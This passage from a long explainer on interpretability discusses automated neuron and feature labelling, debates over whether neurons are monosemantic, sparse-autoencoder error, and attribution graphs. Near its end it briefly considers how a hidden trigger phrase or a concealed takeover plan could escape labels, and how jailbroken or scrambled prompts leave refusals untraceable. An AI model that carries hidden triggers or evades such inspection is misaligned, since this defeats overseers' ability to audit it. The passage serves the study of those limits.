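Another repair is to train a model specifically to explain neurons instead of relying on a general-purpose one. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems, trained a model with 8 billion parameters and used it to label every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers report that the labels match those of a human expert on automated measures. One of them, Jacob Steinhardt, calls the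 labels "at or slightly above human quality" in a talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*.

This explainer still works from activating passages. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the system writes several descriptions of each neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score. In their comparison, its labels passed the activation test for 90% of neurons, against 86% for ordinary labels and 71% to 74% for labels based on output evidence alone. But labels based on output evidence did better on the output test. Training made the explainer better at using activating passages but didn't give it any output evidence.

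Later explainers take in the feature's direction and no passages. Transluce has published one for features in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, and Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, describe another for Google's Gemma 3 models. SAEVerbalizer gives a language model a fixed request for an explanation and adds the feature's direction to the model's activations at one layer, over several tokens of the request:

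$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_f$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{h}_s$ is the activation at token $s$, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_f$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at those tokens. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. The request is the same for every feature, so the direction is the model's only information about the feature.

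They trained the later layers on up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia, after another model had filtered out the poor ones. A language model then judged whether the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for features outside the training set. Labels from the best version, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreed for 52.3%, 56.1% and 80.5% of the features in three test sets. Before training, the same model's labels agreed for no more than 2.5% of any set. The smaller models did much worse, and so did versions that read features from later layers.

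Without further training, the trained model also worked on a second, smaller dictionary for the same layer, with agreement between 56.5% and 65.9%. Reusing it this way would save a lot of work, because researchers who retrain an SAE currently have to run a large body of text through the model being studied again before they can label the new features.

Meng and colleagues say that agreement with Neuronpedia isn't the same as accuracy. One feature fires most strongly on the word "forever" wherever it appears. Neuronpedia describes it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's label is simply "forever". The second label is arguably better, but a measure of agreement can't reflect that.

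SAEVerbalizer reads directions, but it still depends on the strongest activating passages through its training labels. Neuronpedia's labels were written from those passages, so SAEVerbalizer learns to produce the label that an explainer would have written from them. Mistakes that differ from label to label may partly cancel out over 48,000 examples, but a mistake repeated throughout the labels won't, such as naming a topic when the feature responds to a string of letters. Meng and colleagues warn that their model may inherit errors of this kind. Transluce's model also depends on training labels derived from Neuronpedia.

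### What a better explainer can fix

Newer models should make fewer of the most obvious mistakes. They will probably be better at noticing spelling patterns, writing short labels and keeping track of a long investigation. In the sample of 50 labels, five of the 19 failures were simply wrong or hard to read.

Biased evidence is also fixable, but mostly by changing what the explainer receives. The same model wrote better labels when Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed it output tokens as well as passages. An agent can go further and look for its own counterexamples, and a more capable agent should think of more of them. Once someone thinks of testing "coffin", anyone can quickly check whether a feature fires on it. Agents' ability to find such counterexamples is the best reason to expect labels to improve, but it requires researchers to reward them for doing so, which detection and fuzzing scores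 do only weakly.

No explainer can fix a flawed feature. If a feature fires on only half of all harmful requests for no apparent reason, an accurate label has to include that gap, which makes it less useful than the neat label it replaces. DECODE suggests that such faults in the SAE are more common than explainers' mistakes, although the evidence for the exact proportions is poor.

For some features, no explainer finds a pattern. Researchers can test a proposed label's predictions against activations or by removing the feature. The claim that a feature has no pattern gives them no specific prediction to test, so they can only show that one more guess was wrong. A better explainer might find patterns that earlier ones missed, but that would not show that the remaining features are meaningless, and those are the features that matter to someone trying to rule out a hidden mechanism.

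## Whether neurons were readable all along

Researchers have mostly responded to bad labels by trying to improve the explainer or the SAE. Nick Cammarata instead argued, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), that neurons were readable from the start and that poor tools and a few misread examples misled the field. He helped establish the view he now rejects by co-authoring *Zoom In* and starting OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. If he is right, researchers can study a network directly instead of first training a second model to untangle it.

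### The cat and car neuron

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the two share a V shape, found in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours.

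People can find a common thread in almost any two things, so fitting the old examples is weak evidence for the new label. The pool table and the bullet train are stronger evidence, because the label "cats and cars" would not have predicted them. It is less clear how well "V shape" describes the neuron on its own. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Researchers could test the label by collecting many kinds of V-shaped objects and counting how many activate the neuron.

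*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

His main evidence against superposition in image models comes from training improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features together, but he reports that the small versions had coarser neurons instead, such as one for many kinds of car. In larger versions, that neuron split into several for specific cars. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He says that 99% to 100% were after later improvements to the architecture,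 with the same size and training data.

This seems to conflict with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that no newer image model was easier to interpret than the original. But they had crowd workers judge randomly chosen units from each model, whereas Cammarata's figure covers one layer and rests on his own judgement of what is easy. The improvement could be real and confined to the deepest layers. Giving the crowd workers' test to people who have never seen the retrained network would help settle whether it is.

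### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining puzzling neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches into related meanings during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

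If a neuron's meanings grew out of each other, the neuron is much easier to read than one in superposition, because knowing one meaning helps a reader work out the rest. A network in superposition could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings is almost no help in finding the others.

Many of the branches appear only at weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Other apparent mixtures come from the tools. Software reported several unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The software didn't detect this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata also describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but sometimes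 on strings of base64 and on Bengali. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr".

The coffee feature that also fires on "coffin" has a similar explanation.

Recursive generalization allows links through spelling, meaning, shape or the next word, so a determined reader could connect almost anything. As a control, researchers could mix the top passages of two unrelated neurons, present them as one neuron's, and ask the same judge how many jobs the "neuron" has. If the judge often answered "one", the share of neurons judged to have one job would mean little. Watching a neuron develop is better evidence than a link found afterwards, because it can show whether "diy" came between "iy" and "do it yourself".

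### Why 90% and 1.7% aren't comparable

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He contrasts this with the 2023 project, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. In GPT-2 XL, neurons barely go below zero, so only the positive end matters much. Recent models such as Qwen's multiply two numbers to get each neuron's activation:

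$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input to the layer, and $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are the neuron's two lists of weights. The first factor works as a gate. If $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 4, the gate's value is about 3.9, and the activation is about 7.9 when $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 2 and about −7.9 when it is −2. If $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is −4, the gate is almost closed, and the same two inputs give activations of only about −0.14 and 0.14. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations move the stream in opposite directions.

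The two ends of a neuron can respond to different things. If one end fired on Colorado and the other on tax law, an audit would count two ends that each respond to one thing, although the neuron responds to two. If 90% of ends respond to one thing and the two ends of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have two such ends.

The standard of success also changed. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the count behind the 2023 figure: GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. This count is higher than the 1,000 to 1,700 neurons that reached a correlation of 0.8 because capturing half of the variance requires a correlation of only about 0.71. The 2023 figure measures how well a label predicts activations, while the new figure measures whether a pole's activations belong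 together, which they can do even without a good label.

The closest thing to a fair comparison uses the old model, GPT-2 XL, again. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of its neurons and found that about 70% had one main meaning.

| Model and year | Unit | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
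| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neuron | 1.7% | GPT-4's label captures over half of the variance in activation |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neuron | About 70% | The neuron has one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Pole | About 90% | The pole has one main job |

The 70% figure is based on 500 neurons, so its margin of error is about four percentage points. The first two rows cover the same model, so newer models can't explain the jump between them. Better tools and a different standard could each explain it, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers could write new labels for the same 500 neurons and score them with the 2023 simulation test.

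Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, at least at strong activations. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without a number. He also reports similar results for Kimi K3, a model with trillions of parameters.

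### Goodfire's measurements

Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

They first tested how much the weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers to zero on each run of the model. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. The early SAE that raised Pythia-70M's perplexity from 25 to 40 increased its loss by about 15%, even though it replaced the activations of only one layer. The models are too different for a strict comparison, but the result suggests that describing only a neuron's strong activations loses less than one might expect. Tigges and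 colleagues locate most of a neuron's influence in the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its activations.

However, loss is an average over ordinary text. Suppose the average loss is 2, and some mechanism depends on weak activations for one token in every 100,000. If removing them added 5 to the loss on those tokens, the average would rise by 0.00005, or 0.0025%. A small rise in loss is therefore good evidence about what a model usually does, but little evidence about its rarest behaviour.

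In the study's second test, Tigges and colleagues judged whether a neuron has one job by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, rather than by whether the passages that activate it look alike to a person. They grouped the results into "modes", sets of occasions on which the neuron plays a similar part in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more causal importance than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method depends less on a person's interpretation than a search for common themes does, although somebody still has to decide how similar two occasions must be to belong to the same mode. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

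AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers gave each description to a second model, the judge, and tested it in three ways:

- **Detection.** The judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where it fires strongly. The researchers removed the neuron and measured how much of the resulting damage the predicted values could repair.
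- **Input synthesis.** The descriptions helped to produce new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score shares a weakness with other tests against random text. A label can score 95% and still cover hundreds of times as many passages as the neuron fires on. A vague description is less likely to pass input synthesis, but a description of only one of a neuron's modes could pass, since the text needs to trigger the neuron only once.

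Simulation comes closest to the test that Bills and colleagues found too expensive to run widely in 2023. The descriptions recovered 73% of the damage that was restorable, which is not the same as 73% of all the damage:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{damage repaired by the simulated activations}}{\text{most damage that could be repaired}}$$

Suppose removing a neuron does 10 units of damage, of which at most 8 can be restored. A score of 73% means the simulation repairs 73% of those 8 units, or 5.84, which is 58% of the total damage. Even so, the score is much better evidence than a detection score that a description captures something the model uses. A description can't score well merely by naming the right topic, because the judge also has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token.

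### What neurons write

Some support comes from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active in a prompt about a password cracker and in another about the author of a Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but in both the neuron adds the token "John", for the program John the Ripper in the first and the evangelist in the second. Transluce's automated label for the neuron describes only when it activates and doesn't mention John.

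Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same problem with SAE features. It means that some neurons look polysemantic only because researchers read them from the input side. Poles also matter, because this neuron's gate is open only for its negative activations, and somebody who read only the positive ones would miss what it does.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that the context usually makes clear which concept a neuron is contributing, so a reader who knows the context may not need a single label that fits every case. The result doesn't imply that 99% of neurons have only one job, because a neuron that contributes music in one text and chemistry in another would not count toward the 1%.

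They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow what is happening, though not by looking for a single neuron that stores the fact.

### What other researchers object to

The essay drew extravagant praise, some of it from staff at OpenAI, which had an interest in the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the two had discussed an acquisition or partnership. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay.

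Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata concedes in a footnote that the share of neurons that count as single-meaning depends on the definition. He argues that the exact proportion matters less than why meanings share a neuron, because related meanings are much easier to study than arbitrary ones. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn how networks work, but less reassuring if it is to be sure that a neuron has no further meaning.

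Nanda's other objection, reported by Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct without revealing the plan. The companion study addresses this only in part, because it traces neurons into their circuits but establishes what they do only on the text the researchers examined.

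*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises two harsher reactions from MIT Technology Review's coverage. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure doesn't contradict the 90%, because a researcher could know the main function of nine in ten neurons and still not know how they combine to answer a single question. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier.

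Potts commented before the companion study came out. That study reports measurements from ablation and simulation, so "hunch" no longer describes all of the evidence. But everyone who worked on it is at Goodfire, including Cammarata, who is a co-author. He responded to the general reaction by saying that some people had taken his claims too far, that the work isn't a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

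Neurons are also only one part of a language model. The residual stream has no neurons and usually has fewer dimensions than a hidden layer has neurons, so it could hold features in superposition even if every neuron were clean. Researchers train many SAEs on the residual stream for this reason. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that the layers containing neurons are already fairly sparse and tractable. But he expected researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and for attention, which moves information between tokens.

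It is also uncertain how far the results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the large companies knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some to carry over.

### Neurons instead of dictionaries

These results weaken the case for learned dictionaries. A model's neurons are the same for every researcher, while the features of an SAE depend on the dictionary size and the random starting point. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, because they are part of the model. Confidence in dictionaries had already fallen by 2025, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, partly because a feature that seemed to mean "God" could fire on any vaguely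 awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

Dictionaries or simpler tools may still be better for some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

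The case for automated reading is almost unchanged. At five minutes per pole, a million neurons with two poles each would take one person about 83 years. Goodfire didn't do the work by hand either. Agents wrote the descriptions in the companion study, and Cammarata wants researchers to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". A person saw the V shape in five seconds, but only after thousands of hours of work with a much smaller model. These studies would remove the need to train a second network, and with it one source of bad labels. They make premise (5) more plausible for neurons, because agents' descriptions now pass harder tests than the 2023 labels did, but they don't change the support for premise (3).

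Agents, too, may find patterns too easily. Several explainers can agree on a theme that isn't there, as happened in DECODE. An agent told that most neurons have one main function might find one in a random mixture of passages, which is another reason to run the mixed-passage control before trusting a figure like 90%.

A company could afford to label a million neurons. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, and at that rate labeling two poles for each neuron would cost between $780,000 and $3.4 million. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model, reuses functions that neurons acquired earlier. Some labels might therefore remain useful after fine-tuning, but a model trained from scratch would need a new set.

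## What a complete set of labels would leave unexplained

If every unit in a model had a correct label, premise (5) would be true, but the labels might still not explain the model. They would cover only the activity that the labeled dictionary captures, and a second dictionary would need partly different labels. Each label would also describe one unit by itself, as it behaved on the text that researchers happened to use.

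### Activity outside the dictionary

An SAE rebuilds a model's activations from its features, and no label covers the part it fails to rebuild. How large that part looks depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, then measured the model's loss. By the usual metric, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the model's performance. On that metric, zeroing every activation in the layer scores 0%, but zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score well. If a model's loss were 2 normally and 12 with the layer zeroed, an SAE that raised it to 2.18 would score 98.2%, although a 9% rise in loss is large for a language model.

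Gao and colleagues therefore also asked how much training compute a model without an SAE would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with one. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

A larger dictionary reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. The team's results fitted a curve much better when they let it level off above zero. If $k$ features are active on each token, their formula for GPT-4 levels off at this share of the variation in activations:

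$$\text{floor} = e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

This comes to about 20% for 32 active features and 18% for 128. The formula can't hold for an unlimited dictionary, but it suggests that adding more features of the same sort won't close the gap at any dictionary size researchers are likely to train.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the missing activity itself, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They split the error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the original activation and a remainder:

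$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = B\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the real activation, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error. Any features the SAE failed to learn would still be directions in $\mathbf{x}$, so $B\mathbf{x}$ could predict the error they cause. About half of the error was of this kind, and a larger dictionary might turn some of it into features that someone could label.

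The remainder $\mathbf{r}$ was harder to reduce. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, its size stayed about the same when the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features didn't change. In other layers it shrank somewhat. A new SAE trained on $\mathbf{r}$ alone left 59% of its variation unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Those differences are modest, so $\mathbf{r}$ may still contain some ordinary features. It also isn't irrelevant noise, because adding it back improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

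The error is also concentrated on certain tokens, which are mostly the same in larger and smaller SAEs. A dictionary that captures 80% of the activity on average may therefore capture far less on particular passages.

Newer dictionaries still leave part of a model's computation unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. The average error was 21.7% with 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 11.5% with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model. When these features replaced the small model's neurons, it chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the model was very confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

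By 2026 some researchers were avoiding the problem by working with neurons, which require no reconstruction. The evidence on whether neurons work as well as learned features is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues found that strongly active neurons did substantially worse than transcoder features on all their measures, but *ADAG* (2026) cites a result by Arora and colleagues that neuron circuits can be about as sparse as SAE feature circuits. Ignoring neurons' weak activations also reintroduces some error, although Goodfire's measurements suggest it is small.

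### What two correct labels can't predict

Imagine two units in a model that does arithmetic. Unit A fires when the first number ends in 6, unit B fires when the second ends in 9, and both labels are exactly right. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the units fire and 0 when they don't. A third unit combines them and pushes the model toward answers ending in 5:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

When A and B both fire, $c$ is 1 and the answer changes, but when only one of them fires, $c$ is 0 and the answer doesn't change. The model could instead connect the same pair to answers ending in 4, which would be right for multiplication. A and B would have the same labels in either case, so nobody could tell from the labels which answer the model would give. Nanda's example of the neurons for pointed objects and socks has the same structure.

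A complete set would also label the third unit, perhaps as "6 and 9". A label based on the output might also record that this unit promotes a 5. But the final answer also depends on other units, and the same problem arises again at the next step.

Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar with 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues found one set of features that computes the last digit, including a feature for the pair 6 and 9, and another that estimates a total of around 92, which together produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough total and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so even with both the labels and the connections, the researchers couldn't fully predict the result.

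The feature for 6 and 9 exists for a mathematical reason that its label doesn't reveal. Suppose each number makes its own contribution to a unit's input, so that $f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y)$, and the unit fires when $f$ is positive. Then:

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the unit fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the unit must also fire for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. A unit of this kind therefore cannot detect a total of 5 in one step. The model first needs units that each respond to a few pairs of numbers.

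### Building and reading an attribution graph

To find these connections, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph, a map of how features influenced each other while the model chose one token. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the prompt with transcoder features in place of neurons. Wherever the features fall short, add an "error node" that makes up the difference. Keep the model's attention patterns fixed.
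2. For each link between active features, multiply the earlier feature's activation $a_s$ by the strength of its connection to the later one, $w_{s \to t}$. The later feature's input is the sum of these products and similar contributions from the prompt's tokens and the error nodes.
3. Delete the nodes and links that have the least influence on the answer.
4. Label the remaining features and combine those that play the same part into groups called supernodes.
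5. Suppress or amplify the groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Software does the first three steps. People did the fourth, sometimes starting from automated labels, although the researchers generally found human labels more reliable.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Texas are active as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

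Grouping features takes judgement because the same feature can matter for different reasons in different prompts. One of the Texas features responds to the state's law and government, which are irrelevant to the question about Dallas. In a prompt where the model completes an acronym, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters. Their separate labels could all be correct without showing that the features play the same role in this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features and found none sufficient.

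The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. Pruning usually removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Each graph explains one output token, so at three hours per graph, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, though many of those tokens would hardly be worth studying.

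Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes cause some of the failures, because nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. In one example graph from *Circuit Tracing*, features and tokens account for 80% of the input to the important nodes, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt. Gaps compound along a path, so if 80% of the influence is traceable at each of two steps, only 64% is traceable across both.

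Features that stay off cause another problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features are off, but the graph shows only active ones. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

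### Locating a circuit is easier than explaining it

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into a similar difficulty before attribution graphs existed. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examines how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters did little better than guessing when they had to choose a letter, while the largest was right 68% of the time. Researchers therefore couldn't study this skill in the smaller versions.

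Existing methods easily located the last part of the circuit. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one block of neurons, for a total of 5,200 components. Every component adds something to the scores of the possible answers, so the researchers could calculate all the direct contributions together. They found that 45 components supplied 80% of the positive contributions. Inserting those components' activations from a question with a different correct letter was enough to recover almost all of the model's performance on that question.

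The researchers had less success explaining those components. Some attention heads attend to the letter beside the correct answer and copy it. The researchers proposed that these heads represent an item's position in a list, such as "second item", and found a compact description that worked on normal questions. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the description explained only part of what the heads did.

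The study covers only the last stage of the task, on six subjects that Chinchilla handles well, and its methods predate transcoders. But the newer graphs didn't solve this problem. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led to the answer "B". It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step runs through attention, which the method holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs.

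### Text that nobody tested

The random letters also show how an explanation can fit one set of inputs and fail on another. In the November 2026 reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters argues that the choice of texts behind an explanation is of "paramount importance", because the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has seen. The post suggests testing explanations on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on the instructions developers give their models, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

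The post reports no experiments, but Ameisen and colleagues describe a case that supports its argument. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. A safety team would want to understand how a model handles input like this. But almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent activity the dictionary didn't capture, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

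They point out that a transcoder could reproduce the model perfectly on its training text and still have learned a different function, so its outputs would differ from the model's on other text. Labels have the same weakness. If a unit fires on chemistry questions and on a secret trigger phrase, but the phrase appears nowhere in the researchers' text, the unit gets the label "chemistry questions", and that label would be correct for every passage anyone had checked.

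Gao and colleagues trained and tested their GPT-4 dictionary on passages of 64 tokens, so their results don't show how well it captures what the model does halfway through a long document.

### Circuits are too numerous for people too

Supporters of automation have a good reply to much of this. If people can't read 30 million labels, they certainly can't read the connections between the features, which form about 450 trillion pairs. Many of those connections are also misleading, because two features that never fire together can still appear strongly connected. On this view, the need for automation moves from labels to circuits.

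Progress on that task is recent. In July 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still described labelling and grouping features as significant manual labour. A month later, in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and had it sort the features into supernodes. By automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as human-made ones. In 97 of 100 prompts that required two steps to reach a capital city, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate step.

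Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a language model flag the ones a person should look at. This could save people a lot of time. But nobody knows what the groups should contain for an unfamiliar behaviour, unlike a question about capitals, where anyone can work out the intermediate step. The pipeline also works from existing descriptions, so a mislabelled feature can end up in the wrong group.

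Other attempts rely less on existing labels or automate more of the investigation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a rule-based pipeline that groups features by how they respond to a small set of prompts about the relevant concepts. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues use several AI agents to follow the links in a graph and answer questions such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features.

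An automated reader would still need to check the circuits it proposes, and the usual test can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. In a simplified version, an activation has two parts, $(c, d)$. The value of $c$ tracks a concept, but nothing later in the model uses it. The value of $d$ controls the answer but is always 0 on normal text.

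One prompt gives $(-1, 0)$ and a contrasting prompt gives $(1, 0)$. A researcher who thinks the direction $(1, 1)$ represents the concept copies the second prompt's value along that direction into the first. This adds $(1, 1)$ and produces $(0, 1)$. The model never used $c$, but the answer changes because the intervention set $d$ to 1 and activated a route that was inactive before. The test therefore appears to confirm that the model uses the direction, when it doesn't. An agent that runs thousands of such tests without further controls could confirm many circuits that don't exist.

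Automated reading would let researchers examine many more graphs, but it would also leave the other gaps in place, including the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only very modest evidence of safety, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

People can't read every connection, as the reply says, but that doesn't show that anyone needs a complete set of labels first. Software can build and prune a graph before anyone has labelled a feature. The pruned graph for one prompt often has a few hundred nodes, so a researcher who wants to explain a single answer needs labels only for those features, not for the other 30 million.

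## Whether every unit has to be examined

Premise (1) supports automation only if understanding a model requires an account of nearly all its units. That depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer asking why a model has started giving dangerous medical advice may need to examine only a few dozen features. But if a regulator wants assurance that the model contains nothing dangerous, someone would seem to have to examine all of it.

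### Choosing features by their effect

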